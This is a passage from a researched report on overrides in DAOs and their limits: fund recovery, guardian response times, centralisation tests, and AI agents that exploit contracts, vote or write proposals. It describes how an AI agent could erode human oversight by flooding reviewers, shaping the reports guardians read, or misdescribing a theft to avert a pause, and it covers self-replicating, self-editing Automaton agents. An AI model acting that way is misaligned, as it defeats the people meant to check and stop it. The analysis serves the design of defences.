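These cases suggest three conditions for getting money back without the recipient's cooperation. The assets must still be on a network, or in a token, where someone can freeze or move them. The people with that power must know which address holds the assets, and enough of them must agree to act.

The first condition can stop being true within minutes, because a recipient can exchange the asset for another or move it to a different network. StakeWise could burn its own tokens but not ether received in exchange for them.

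Blockchains make it easy to follow payments between addresses, so people can often meet the second condition without knowing who the thief is. But they can make mistakes when funds pass through shared services. Travers Smith warns that a DAO might seize an innocent person's assets, and that the owner could have a claim against both the DAO and whoever received the money.

The number of people who have to agree varies widely. Circle can block an address on its own, Arbitrum needs nine council members, and Ethereum needed most of its community. People agree most easily when the loss is large and the culprit is clearly a thief. The Kelp and Binance cases both involved hundreds of millions of dollars or more and suspected North Korean hackers, so they are weak evidence of what a council would do about a smaller or less clear-cut loss.

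### A mistaken payment by the treasury agent

Suppose the invented DAO also lets its agent pay contractors, and the agent sends $1 million to a stranger because it copied the wrong address from an old message. The DAO can see exactly where the money went. No theft has occurred, however, and the stranger did nothing except own an address. The chance of recovery depends heavily on what the agent sent:

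| Payment | Who could reverse it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| USDC on Ethereum | Circle | It may want a court order, and the recipient could exchange the tokens first |
| Ether on Arbitrum | Nine of the twelve council members | They would have to use an emergency power for one customer's error |
| Ether on Ethereum | Its users, through a fork | They would not split the network over $1 million |
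| A token the DAO issues and can burn | The DAO | An innocent buyer may own the tokens by then |

In the USDC case, the DAO has a reasonable legal argument, since many countries require people to return money they received by mistake. A court can freeze assets without knowing the owner's name, as the Abu Dhabi court did with Binance's attackers. But the DAO would need lawyers and a court willing to act quickly, and Lobstar Wilde's recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes.

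The DAO's members might also disagree about whether to try to reverse a payment. An agent with authority to make payments may have made a bad decision rather than a mistake, and a stranger who asked for help and received too much could reasonably believe the money was a gift. If networks reversed payments whenever senders regretted them, nobody could safely deliver goods in exchange for payment.

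The DAO should first message the recipient and offer a reward for returning the money. Even thieves sometimes agree, as when the person who took $611 million from the Poly Network bridge returned it in 2021.

The DAO could avoid most of this difficulty by sending the agent's larger payments through a contract that holds the money for 48 hours and lets the guardian cancel. The payment to the contract would be final, but the stranger would not yet have the money. The DAO could then correct a wrong address without asking an issuer or a court for help, though contractors would wait two more days to be paid.

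## Whether people can still use the override: speed, attention and influence

A 48-hour hold on large payments helps only if someone checks the payment in time and sees that it is wrong. Pauses and vetoes have the same weakness. An AI agent can make this worse by acting faster than people respond and producing more proposals than they can read. The agent may also write the advice they rely on to decide.

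### How quickly people have responded

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. Ten were economic collapses, such as the collapse of the stablecoin Terra, and accounted for $61.8 billion of the losses. No emergency power would have applied to another 94, which included phishing and frauds by a project's own founders. The remaining 601 were exploits in which someone could in principle have intervened, and they caused $9.6 billion in losses.

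People used an emergency power in 130 of the 601 cases, or about 22%. Those 130 account for $7.51 billion, so people intervened far more often when a lot of money was at stake. Guardians were not necessarily inattentive in the other 471 cases, because many of the contracts may have had no pause function.

For 52 interventions, Elem and Talmon could verify the timing and the result:

| Who acted | Cases | Median time to contain | Average success |
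|---|---|---|---|
| Signer set (a fixed group of key holders) | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated body (a council with a limited mandate) | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Governance (a vote or a decision by the whole community) | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

Success here is the average of the percentages given to each case, not the share of cases that went well. Each percentage seems to be roughly the share of the money people saved. For example, the Sui validators froze $162 million of the $220 million stolen from Cetus, and that case scores 73%.

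In most of the five governance cases, the money had already stopped moving when people made their decision, so the last column doesn't show that slow votes work best. Validators on Sui froze the thief's accounts before the vote, Gnosis Chain also had a freeze in place before its fork, and The DAO's own code held the thief's ether for weeks. In a fourth case, MakerDAO's members were responding to a fall in the price of USDC, and there was no thief to stop. Elem and Talmon accept that the group is small and mixed, and that its success is closer to recovery than to containment.

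Councils took longer than signer sets but saved a larger share, the opposite of what one would expect if speed were all that mattered. This difference is also hard to interpret. There were only nine council cases, so a few slow thefts could explain it. Projects with councils may also be larger and better prepared.

Half an hour is an optimistic estimate of a guardian's response time. Elem and Talmon measure from the first credible alert, so their times leave out any period before someone noticed the theft. In March 2022 thieves took $625 million from the Ronin bridge, and nobody detected it for six days. Elem and Talmon's median times are 90 minutes for actions against one account or feature and 114 minutes for those covering a whole protocol or network. Since signer sets handled most of the cases, many of them probably took much longer than 30 minutes. In half of the broader interventions,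 people saved 10% or less.

A quick response can also fail. During the Balancer attack in 2025, the Sonic network froze the thief's account within two hours, but the freeze did not block permits, which are messages an account's owner can sign to let another address withdraw tokens. The thief used permits to move the tokens through an unfrozen account, and 78.5% of the money was lost.

Some projects require fewer signatures so that they can act faster. Liqwid, a lending platform, let its core team halt its markets with a single signature, aiming to stop them within 5 to 15 minutes, and also kept a slower guardian multisig. Elem and Talmon recommend that projects publish their criteria for intervening in advance, such as the share of funds at risk, which would leave key holders less to argue about during an attack.

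### Response time against loss

How much a stop saves depends on how fast the money is leaving. Suppose a thief attacks the invented DAO's $50 million treasury, and compare a stop after 30 minutes, the median for signer sets, with one after 75 minutes, the middle of the range for councils:

| How the money leaves | Lost if people stop it after 30 minutes | Lost if people stop it after 75 minutes |
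|---|---|---|
| All in one transaction | $50 million | $50 million |
| $1 million a minute | $30 million | $50 million |
| Evenly over ten hours | $2.5 million | $6.25 million |

If the thief takes $1 million a minute, the faster group saves $20 million and the slower group saves nothing. If the same theft takes ten hours, both groups save most of the treasury, and the slower group loses $3.75 million more because it takes 45 minutes longer to act. Drift's attackers needed about two and a half hours for most of their withdrawals, so a guardian reacting at a typical speed could have saved a good deal of the money. A person can't react in time to stop a theft that happens in a single transaction.

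These loss figures apply only if the alarm goes off as the theft begins. If nobody notices for the first 20 minutes, a group that needs another 30 minutes to act saves nothing when the thief is taking $1 million a minute.

Limiting how quickly funds can move, as the daily cap on the treasury agent's transfers does, can make a DAO's guardian more useful even if it responds no faster.

### The expected cost of an emergency power

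Elem and Talmon combine speed with the drawbacks of emergency powers in one formula. For an arrangement *m*, such as a multisig or a council,

ExpectedCost(*m*) = CentralizationCost(*m*) + Σ Pr[*h*] × (Time(*m*) × DamageRate(*h*) + BlastRate(*m*))

The sum covers each kind of harmful event *h* that might happen. Pr[*h*] is the event's probability, DamageRate is the money lost per minute, and Time is the number of minutes until the arrangement contains the event. BlastRate is the harm the intervention does to uninvolved people. CentralizationCost is the harm from having the power at all, because users may trust a project less if a few people can interfere with it. The DAO bears this harm even if nobody uses the power. The designer should choose the arrangement with the lowest total.

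Suppose the treasury has a 5% chance each year of a theft at $1 million a minute. With a multisig that responds in 30 minutes, the expected loss is 5% of $30 million, or $1.5 million a year. A council that responds in 75 minutes would act after the whole $50 million treasury was gone, so the expected loss is 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million a year. The DAO should therefore prefer the multisig unless the extra distrust costs more than the $1 million a year it saves. For the ten-hour theft, the saving falls to $187,500 a year.

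The missing upper limit on losses is easy to add, but the treatment of BlastRate is more doubtful. Elem and Talmon count it once per event, however long the intervention lasts, arguing that a three-hour pause does not do three times the harm of a one-hour pause. That may be true of the initial shock, but an idle treasury loses interest every day, and borrowers who cannot repay are in more danger the longer a pause lasts. The formula also has no term for pauses triggered by false alarms.

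CentralizationCost is the hardest part to measure. Elem and Talmon calculate it as

CentralizationCost(*m*) = MarketCap × DiscountRate(*m*) × (1 − *s*)

MarketCap is the value of all the project's tokens, DiscountRate is the fraction by which the power lowers that value, and *s* is a score from −1 to 1 for how people feel about interventions. To get *s*, Elem and Talmon ran 271 posts from forums and X through VADER, a program that rates text using a list of positive and negative words. Posts about StakeWise's rescue averaged +0.210, and posts about an intervention at Aave averaged −0.201.

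Suppose the invented DAO's tokens are worth $100 million and the discount rate is 2%. A score of +0.210 makes the cost $1.58 million, and a score of −0.201 makes it $2.4 million. The difference of about $820,000 is nearly as large as the multisig's whole advantage from speed, yet each score comes from only 20 posts. A word list also can't reliably distinguish anger at a thief from anger at the people who froze the thief's account.

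Elem and Talmon say the scores validate their prediction that public support lowers the cost of emergency powers. But they built that relationship into the formula, and they did not measure whether projects with happier users had more valuable tokens. Elsewhere, they more cautiously advise designers to treat these costs as an aid to thinking, not as quantities anyone can estimate with confidence.

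The paper also says that losses follow a power law, in which a few huge events make up most of the total. As support, it cites a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and a fitted curve, and reports a gap of 0.150 with a *p*-value below 0.001. In the usual form of this test, a *p*-value that low means that so large a gap would be very unlikely if the losses followed the curve. The result therefore seems to count against the power law.

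Their practical conclusion does not depend on the power law, because fewer than 50 of the 601 incidents caused about 80% of the losses. A guardian's value thus depends mostly on how it performs in one or two very large emergencies, and a good record in small ones is limited evidence of how it will perform in large ones.

### AI systems that find and exploit flaws

In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published EVMbench, a test built from 120 flaws that auditors had found in real contracts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the best agent exploited 72% of the flaws it was tested on, and the best repair rate was 41.5%. The best detection rate was 45.6%. Hints about a flaw's location raised the rate of successful exploits from 63% to 96%. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) added 22 real incidents from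 after mid-February 2026, and found that detection results were unstable and that a different model was best at exploiting flaws.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 541 past thefts and let agents attack copies of the blockchains as they stood at the time. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, obtained on average 43.7% of the original thief's profit per case. Over 200 cases it took $57.4 million in simulated money, at a cost of $2.39 per case. Unlike a real attacker, the agents were told which function was faulty and what type of flaw it had. When Codex had to find these itself, it scored 37.5%.

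Attacks this cheap are worth trying even on small contracts. The median thief in Huang and colleagues' collection made $49,000, and a contract holding about that much is unlikely to have seven key holders on call. The models in both tests are no longer the newest, so attackers can probably do more now than the scores suggest.

The agents were much worse at repairs. Codex wrote a patch that blocked the original attack in 47.9% of cases, but the patch also kept ordinary transactions working in only 23.4%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases but kept ordinary transactions working in only 1.1%. Even a perfect patch often could not have been applied to the existing contract, because only 153 of the 541 cases involved upgradeable proxies.

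Guardians therefore face more attacks with less warning. An attacker can use AI to prepare a theft in private and then carry it out in a single transaction, so people have to do most of their useful work beforehand, by examining the code, the limits and the proposals that could change them.

### Ten reviewers and one tool

Review works well when many people do it independently. Suppose ten members each read every proposal, and each has a 30% chance of catching a bad one. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so at least one of them catches it about 97% of the time.

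Now suppose all ten paste the proposal into the same AI tool and accept its answer. If the tool also catches 30% of bad proposals, the group may catch only 30%, because everyone misses the flaws the tool misses. Outsiders would see the same ten approvals as if each person had reviewed the proposal independently.

| How the ten members review | Chance that someone catches a bad proposal |
|---|---|
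| All ten read it independently | 97% |
| Three read it, and seven rely on one tool that catches 30% | 76% |
| All ten rely on one tool that catches 60% | 60% |
| All ten rely on one tool that catches 30% | 30% |
| All ten read it, and then also use the tool that catches 30% | 98% |

A tool twice as good as a person would catch fewer malicious proposals than three independent readers, who would catch 66%. Real reviewers read the same forum and trust the same experts, so they are never fully independent, and 97% is an upper limit. If attackers can also use the tool, they can keep rewriting a malicious proposal until the tool approves it, and its chance of catching that proposal falls towards zero.

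The number of proposals also matters. Suppose each of the ten members has five hours a week and a proposal takes an hour to read. If there are five proposals a week, every member can read them all. If an AI agent starts submitting 50, even without intending harm, each member can read only one in ten. The chance that a particular member reads and catches a bad proposal drops to 3%, and the chance that at least one of the ten does drops to 26%. Dividing the work so that every proposal gets exactly one reader raises this to only 30%.

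### How carefully DAO members review proposals

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that turnout in DAO votes is frequently well below 10% of eligible members. Among the 3,383 proposals it covers from eight large DAOs, the median proposal had 145 voters and a quarter had about ten or fewer. Fortune (2026) reports that a small group of large holders often determines the result, so whether those holders read the proposal can matter more than turnout.

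People who do vote usually approve. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, cite a finding that proposals at Compound received 88.6% support on average, with a median of 97.7%. They then examined 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on Snapshot, a website where many DAOs vote, between 2020 and 2023. For each option on a ballot, they recorded whether it came first in the list, whether it meant approval, and whether the proposal's author had voted for it. They used a statistical model to separate the three:

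| Feature of the option | Extra share of voting power |
|---|---|
| The author voted for it | 58.8 percentage points |
| It approves the proposal | 27.1 percentage points |
| It comes first in the list | 7.7 percentage points |

Part of the proposal author's advantage comes from the author's own tokens. In proposals where both the author and other people voted, removing the author's tokens reduced the advantage from 45.6 points to 29.7, so about two-thirds of it came from other voters. About a quarter of the ballot options in the main sample belonged to proposals with at most one vote, but the advantage was still between 27 and 33 points in the largest financial DAOs, where more was at stake.

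Balietti and colleagues stress that these are associations. Proposal authors often discuss an idea in a forum first and drop it if people object, so the proposals that reach a vote should be better than average. A high approval rate can therefore mean that the real review took place before the vote. Voters may also be right to trust an author who knows the subject.

But a vote that nearly always goes the author's way is a weak defence against a mistaken or dishonest author. Compound's faulty Proposal 62 passed with no votes against it. If the author is an AI agent with a long record of sensible proposals, members will have good reason to stop reading them, and they will be paying the least attention when the agent makes its first serious mistake.

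Snapshot's usual ballot shows the proposal author's identity, everyone's votes and the running total while voting is open. Balietti and colleagues argue that these are governance decisions rather than neutral website features. A DAO could hide the votes until the end and list the options in random order. The study did not test whether these changes would make voters more careful, but hiding the votes would at least stop people from copying the author's vote.

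### Agents that write proposals and vote

AI tools make it much easier to write a proposal. *Toward Web 4.0* describes AgentDAO, which turns a request in plain language into the contract calls that would carry it out. This lets members who cannot program take part, but the author and most voters may be unable to check whether the calls match the description.

AI agents can also vote, and ForkLog notes that they can submit proposals and act as delegates for other token holders. Most holders already leave this work to a small, active minority, so delegating it to a program is a small change for them.

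Capponi and colleagues simulated how such an agent would vote on the 3,383 past proposals. For each one, their software gathered the text, the forum discussion, the pattern of votes and the market's reaction to similar decisions. It then prompted a language model, gpt-4o-mini, to choose the option that would most help the organisation's long-term growth and to explain why.

The agent agreed with the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. Capponi and colleagues conclude that it could stand in for an average voter. However, high agreement was easy to achieve because most of the votes were one-sided. The winning option had 94% of the voting power on average, and an agent that approved everything would also have matched most results. In the 156 proposals where the winning option had at most 60%, the agent matched the result only 54% of the time. The model's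 training data may also have included some of these proposals and their results.

The agent hardly used the debate. When Capponi and colleagues hid the discussion and the votes so far, it changed its choice in only 4% of cases and still matched 91.7% of results. Its vote depended mainly on the proposal's content and on past cases. That makes it less likely to follow a crowd, but it gives whoever writes the proposal a great deal of influence.

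The experiment also compared the agent's choices with later changes in token prices. Prices rose after about 46% to 52% of the yes-or-no decisions the agent endorsed, and after 46% to 48% of those the DAOs actually made. Capponi and colleagues see this as evidence that the agent's decisions were economically sound. Since both ranges are close to 50%, they are better evidence that price changes over a few days are a poor measure of whether a decision was good.

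Capponi and colleagues did not test whether an agent would vote against a harmful proposal disguised as a routine one, which is the important question for an override. They do list deliberately misleading inputs among their plans for future work. An agent that imitates the typical voter would presumably have approved Proposal 62 like everyone else.

Much less evidence exists about AI agents whose votes count. Capponi and colleagues mention proposals for personal voting agents at Arbitrum. Programs also have influence without voting. At Aave, for example, an automated update from Chaos Labs led to wrongful liquidations.

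### Buterin's personal voting agents

In February 2026 Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed that DAO members use personal AI agents to help them vote. Each agent would learn a member's preferences and represent that member. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Buterin Says DAOs Struggle With Human Attention Scarcity* reports that he sees limited attention as a basic problem of decentralised governance. He opposed putting an AI system in charge, partly because a weak one could flood a DAO with poor judgements.

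The same month, Buterin criticised a developer's work on autonomous agents. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his objection to "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI. A personal voting agent could also lengthen that distance if its owner never checks what it does. An agent that handled routine votes and asked its owner about the important or unclear ones would be much closer to Buterin's aim. But if the agent decides which votes are important, a well-disguised proposal may never reach the owner.

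Personal agents could also be less diverse than their owners. Suppose 1,000 members with equal votes use personal agents, and 600 of the agents run on the same model. A proposal whose wording misleads this model could win the vote with 60% support, even though each agent has learned from a different person. Turnout would be 100%, but the DAO would have fewer independent judgements than it had with 145 human voters.

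*Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues for the opposite remedy. In its design, BeTrueCore, verified people cast encrypted votes, and AI systems can read information but not vote. Nobody sees the results until a fixed time each day, which would stop people from voting for whichever option is ahead. The design is untested, and parts of it are hard to take seriously. For example, it appeals to disputed research claiming that random number generators react to world events. It would also weight people's votes by the quality of their past ethical judgements, so whoever defined quality would have great power.

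AI systems that are barred from voting can still influence votes, because a verified person can ask a chatbot what to choose and then cast the vote by hand.

### What a signature proves

A blockchain cannot distinguish these situations, because its nodes check only whether a signature came from the right key. The signature is equally valid whether the key holder studied the transaction for an hour, clicked "approve" on an AI tool's advice, gave the key to a program, or misunderstood the transaction, as Drift's council members did.

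Attestation does not solve this problem. As Allen and colleagues explain, a certificate can tie an output to the program that produced it, so a DAO could verify that a program cast a vote. But there is no certificate for a person's thinking, so the DAO could not verify that someone voted without a program's help.

A multisig gives less protection when its holders all rely on the same AI assistant. Suppose each of the guardian's seven holders has a 5% chance of mistaking a malicious transaction for a safe one. If they judge independently, the chance that four or more make the mistake is about 0.02%. If all seven rely on one assistant to explain transactions, an attacker needs to deceive only that assistant. If it makes the mistake 5% of the time, the chance is 5%, or roughly 250 times higher.

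The assistant can also prevent a pause by describing a theft as a normal move between markets, since four key holders may then decide that no pause is necessary. The risk is greatest when the treasury agent writes the reports that its own guardian reads. Even an honest agent would leave out what it hadn't noticed, as Lobstar Wilde would have left out its missing balance. The key holders should therefore get the balances and pending transactions directly from the blockchain.

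Adding a second AI agent as a supervisor is a limited safeguard. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, where staff talked it into steep discounts. Anthropic later tried again with better models and oversight tools, including a second agent that acted as chief executive. The shop did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but when Wall Street Journal journalists used the same system, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

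### Keeping a human decision in the process

A DAO could reserve its veto for verified people. It might appoint known individuals and require each to confirm a veto in person or on a separate device. An AI agent could then not gain additional vetoes by acquiring more tokens or running thousands of copies of a program.

Verification shows that a person took part, but not that they thought about the decision. People can also lend or sell their verified accounts. More seriously, a veto does nothing if nobody uses it, as happened at Yuan Finance.

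The DAO could require explicit approval for the most dangerous changes, while still letting routine proposals pass unless someone objects. A proposal to add a market, raise the agent's limit or replace code would expire unless, say, three verified people had approved it and each had written down what it does. If they were too busy, the change would not happen, which is usually safer than letting it take effect unread. Useful changes would sometimes wait for weeks, so the DAO should keep the list of changes that need approval short.

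The DAO can also protect its members' attention. It could limit the agent to five open proposals at a time, so that ten people can read them all. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the AI tool's, so that the tool adds to their work instead of replacing it. The three approvers could agree to use different tools, though different models are often trained on similar data and may make some of the same mistakes.

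The law is unlikely to require such habits soon. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act's oversight rules suit agents badly because agents are meant to work largely without people. Many agents also don't count as high-risk systems under the Act. The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

A DAO can test whether its override works. It could hold unannounced drills in which the guardian must pause a copy of the treasury, and record how long it takes to collect four signatures. It could also plant harmless proposals with deliberate flaws, after giving a sealed description of each to someone outside the review, and count how many the reviewers catch. If each of ten reviewers catches about 30% of the flaws and together they catch nearly all of them, they are working independently. If together they also catch only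 about 30%, they are catching the same flaws, and the DAO in effect has one reviewer.

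## Who holds the override, and whether it recentralizes a DAO

People who can stop an AI agent's transactions can usually stop other people's too. The guardian of the invented treasury can pause it if the agent goes wrong, or if four key holders dislike something the members have just approved. A DAO that adds overrides to control its agent may therefore put a few people back in charge.

### Five tests of centralisation

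"Decentralised" has no settled meaning. Axelsen, Jensen and Ross (2022), in *When is a DAO Decentralized?*, reviewed earlier research, interviewed eight specialists and proposed judging a DAO on token-weighted voting, infrastructure, governance, escalation and reputation. They call a DAO sufficiently decentralised if its design resists collusion and its governance is open and transparent to everyone. Those criteria suit a whole organisation. For a single power, such as pausing or upgrading a contract, narrower questions are easier to answer:

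- How few people can use the power?
- What can they do with it?
- How long does it last?
- Can anyone else veto its use, or leave before it takes effect?
- Who can replace the holders?

A description of who holds the override should count independent people or organisations, not keys. In *The Stages Framework*, L2BEAT, a research group that rates rollups, counts all the addresses belonging to one organisation as a single member. If a multisig needs six of eight signatures and one company holds four of the keys, the company needs only two other signers, so three parties can act, not six.

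A group meant to check another can also have the same members. Arbitrum once had two multisigs with the same twelve signers. The first could start an upgrade with seven signatures, and the upgrade took effect after 13 days. The second, which had a higher threshold, was supposed to stop any malicious upgrade. But once seven signers had agreed to an upgrade, only five remained, too few to stop it. The real threshold was therefore seven, according to a proposal on Goverland. Both multisigs now require nine signatures.

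### Three arrangements for the treasury

Suppose the example DAO is choosing between three arrangements. In the first, one administrator has a key that can replace the treasury's code. In the second, a 4-of-7 council can only pause the treasury, for up to 14 days at a time, and loses this power after a year unless the members renew it. The third has no guardian, so every decision needs a token vote and a 48-hour wait.

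| Test | One admin key | Pause-only council | Token vote alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest people who can act | One | Four | As many as it takes to outvote the rest, possibly one |
| What they can do | Anything, including taking the $50 million | Stop the agent for up to 14 days | Anything, including taking the $50 million |
| How long the power lasts | Until the holder gives it up | One year, unless members renew it | Indefinitely |
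| Veto or exit | None | Members can vote to lift a pause | Members have two days to sell their tokens |
| Who can replace the holders | Only the holder | The members | Nobody, though holders can sell their tokens |

The admin key fails every test. The council does well mainly because its powers are so limited. The token vote is as powerful as the admin key, and its safety depends on how many people it takes to win a vote.

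A pause-only council can't run the treasury, so the DAO would still need token votes for everything except pausing. The council takes power from the members only during a pause, which lasts about five days if the members vote immediately to lift it. But if the council could pause again the day after each pause ended, it could keep the agent idle for most of the year. Lido prevents this with a rule that the council loses its pause power once it uses it.

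### Whether token voting is a fair baseline

Few DAOs are ruled by the whole community, although critics of guardians often compare them with that. Suppose the invented DAO has 100 million tokens worth $1 each, and members usually vote with 8 million of them. Five members with 1% of the supply each can pass anything, because their 5 million tokens are a majority of the votes. An outsider who bought slightly more than 8 million tokens could outvote all the usual voters. At the market price this would cost about $8 million, far less than the $50 million in the treasury. Buying so many tokens would push the price up, and the threat might bring other members out to vote, but the cost would still be far below the value of the treasury.

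Elem and Talmon liken a fixed group of signers to an oligarchy, a council to representative democracy and a token vote to direct democracy. But in most DAOs, people with more tokens get more votes, so a token vote is closer to a shareholder vote than to direct democracy. Elem and Talmon also cite research that attributes more than $300 million of losses at large DAOs to borrowed votes, manipulated off-chain voting and pressure on token holders.

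Even a popular proposal can depend on a few large voters. In 2024 Arbitrum's members voted on whether to restructure their security council to keep their L2BEAT rating. According to the voting website Tally, 188.6 million votes were in favour and only about 77,000 against, but the total was only 7% above the minimum for a valid result. If delegates with 13 million votes had stayed away, the proposal would have failed. The votes came from 4,172 addresses, but that doesn't show how many people were represented, because one person can have several addresses and one delegate can vote for thousands of people.

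Whether a council concentrates power depends on who held power before the council existed. If five large token holders already decide everything, a council of independent people who can block them spreads power more widely. A council does little to spread power if those same five holders choose its members.

### Code beyond anyone's reach

Some people think nobody should have an override. Aztec, an Ethereum rollup, put this into practice when its governance gave up ownership of the rollup's contract. According to The Defiant, the code became immutable, no administrator can overrule it, and users can always withdraw through an escape hatch.

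The best argument for this position is that people who have never met can do business through a contract because they can read what it will do. If someone can change the code, what it will do depends on that person's honesty and competence. Even an honest person with that power may be deceived, as Drift's council members were, or act under threat. Nobody gains by threatening or bribing someone without that power. StakeWise's members gave up the power to burn users' tokens even though it had just been used to defeat a theft.

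Elem and Talmon describe a paradox in which communities demand intervention during a crisis, but at other times regard the power to intervene as a backdoor that makes the project less trustworthy.

Giving up an override makes sense only if the code is good enough to manage without it. L2BEAT's explainer *The Stages Framework* (2025) warns that its ratings measure decentralisation and not security, and that a team could easily launch a very unsafe project with the top rating. It suggests that a team decentralise when the risk from the people in charge becomes greater than the risk from bugs. A simple version of that comparison favours keeping an override if

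*b* × *s* × *L* > *c* × *M*

Here *b* is the yearly chance of a serious attack on the code, *s* is the share of the money the override would save, and *L* is the amount at risk. *c* is the yearly chance that someone captures or misuses the override, and *M* is the damage they could do with it.

Suppose the treasury has a 5% chance of an attack each year and an override would save 40% of its $50 million. The override is then worth $1 million a year. A captured upgrade key could cost the DAO its whole treasury, so the DAO should keep an upgrade key only if the chance of capture is below 2% a year. A malicious 14-day pause would cost about $19,000 in lost interest if the treasury had no loans, so the power to pause would be worth keeping even if someone abused it every year.

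The case for immutable code is therefore much stronger against upgrade powers than against a narrow pause. It also gets stronger as developers find and fix bugs. But AI tools that discover old flaws can raise *b* again, and a DAO that has given up its upgrade key can't recover it.

### Networks that can freeze accounts

The people who operate a network may be able to block users of even an immutable contract. The security laboratory of Bybit, a large exchange that had lost $1.5 billion to North Korean hackers, scanned 166 networks and found that 16 could freeze funds and another 19 could easily add the ability. Bybit (2025) used AI to search the networks' code for blacklists, transaction filters and settings that operators could change, and researchers then checked each case.

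Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues* lists 16 networks with blacklists. Five, including VeChain, have the blacklist in the software itself, ten keep it in a settings file, and one uses a smart contract.

VeChain called the report "clickbait" and "factually incorrect". After a $6.6 million theft in 2019, its community had approved a one-time blocklist and the burning of 727 million VET, the network's currency. VeChain said its software lets validators reject an address's transactions only after a community vote, and that no one can seize funds or unilaterally freeze them.

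VeChain confirms in its own description that its software can stop an account's money from being moved. The dispute is about who has to agree to a freeze. Bybit's count shows what a network's operators can do, but a freeze that needs a community vote is much less centralised than one an administrator can order alone.

The count also misses powers that people can create when they need them. Arbitrum was among the 19 networks without a freezing function, but about five months later its security council moved the Kelp thieves' ether by briefly replacing a contract. Neither of the lists in Protos includes Sonic, which froze an account the same month Bybit published its scan. Armin Reiter of A31 Labs told Protos that any blockchain can add a freeze if its validators or miners accept the change. A DAO that wants no one to be able to override its contract therefore has to ask how few people can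 change the network's software.

### Narrow powers with an end date

A middle position accepts overrides if they are narrow, temporary and accountable. Elem and Talmon support it with principles from constitutional law: governments should use emergency powers only as a last resort, have no powers beyond those written down, do no more than the threat requires, and aim to restore normal government.

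L2BEAT has turned a similar idea into a ladder for rollups, on which a council's powers shrink as the code matures. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, describes the stages by when a council may overrule the code:

| Stage | When the council can overrule the code | Notice users get of other upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whenever a simple majority agrees | No minimum |
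| 1 | When at least 75% of the members agree | At least 7 days to leave |
| 2 | Only for errors that the blockchain itself can detect | At least 30 days to leave |

One example of a detectable error is two valid proofs that contradict each other, which show that the proof system is faulty without relying on anyone's opinion. A Stage 1 council must have at least eight members and publish their names or pseudonyms. Buterin adds that enough members to block a decision must come from outside the company that runs the rollup. If a decision needs six of eight votes, at least three members must be outsiders, so that the company has no more than five votes. Base, the rollup run by Coinbase, says its council meets this requirement.

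These rules barely cover how members get their seats, which varies considerably between councils. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) compares five councils from first-hand experience. Arbitrum's token holders elect twelve members in two groups of six, for one-year terms. Optimism also holds elections, but the winners join only if the sitting council signs the change, which no code forces it to do. Taiko's team chose all nine members of its council, including some of its own employees.

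Scroll's team chose independent and technically skilled members for its council, then later abolished the council without a DAO vote. L2BEAT argues that a change that gives a team sole power over upgrades deserves a vote and at least 30 days' notice, instead of the usual seven. Scroll's council looked good on most of the five tests, but the team could remove it, so its protection lasted only as long as the team wanted.

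L2BEAT also reports that attackers have not yet succeeded in deceiving or hacking a security council. This can apply only to the rollup councils L2BEAT studies, because attackers deceived Drift's 2-of-5 group, which was also called a security council, less than four months before L2BEAT published the claim. The rollup councils have more members and higher thresholds, and several have members who check each upgrade themselves. Checking takes time, and Arbitrum's council needs at least 24 hours for most actions, so L2BEAT recommends letting the rollup's operator pause it and making each pause expire automatically.

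A system can also come to depend too heavily on its council. On Starknet, another rollup, one company normally produces the proofs that let users withdraw. If it stops, any three of the twelve council members are supposed to take over. In its *Stage 1 requirements update*, L2BEAT doubts that they could do so quickly, since the work takes considerable equipment and coordination, and notes that nobody has specified how a blocked user would contact them. L2BEAT proposed that users' guarantees should hold even if the council disappears permanently. A counter-proposal in the same discussion was to leave this requirement for Stage 2, and L2BEAT's published requirements do not include it. The invented treasury would meet such a requirement, because its members could still vote to move the money if all seven guardians disappeared.

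### Automaton and the "feedback distance"

A third position concerns agents more than contracts. It holds that people should not put AI agents beyond human reach at all. The argument became public in February 2026, when Sigil Wen, the founder of Conway Research, announced Automaton, free software for running an agent that pays its own way. Conway Research's *Automaton* describes how it works:

1. On its first start, the software creates an Ethereum wallet and takes an opening instruction from the person who set it up.
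2. The agent then works in a continuous loop. The model considers its situation, uses tools such as a server or a blockchain transaction, and sees the results.
3. The agent pays for its servers and its model. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model, and at zero it stops.
4. The agent can edit its own code while running. A successful agent can start another, with its own wallet, money and instructions.

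The agents have a "constitution" of three ranked laws: never harm people, earn money honestly, and never deceive anyone. The software stops an agent from editing these laws. The agent's creator has the right to inspect every other change it makes to itself, but that right does not by itself let the creator veto a change. The code is open source, so anyone can publish a copy without the laws.

Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment*, counts more than 18,000 registered agents within days. They were less independent than the announcement suggested, since an agent whose creator pays for its server has a sponsor who can stop paying. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said he was adding server credit $1,000 at a time, that the agents used it up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal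 credit cards.

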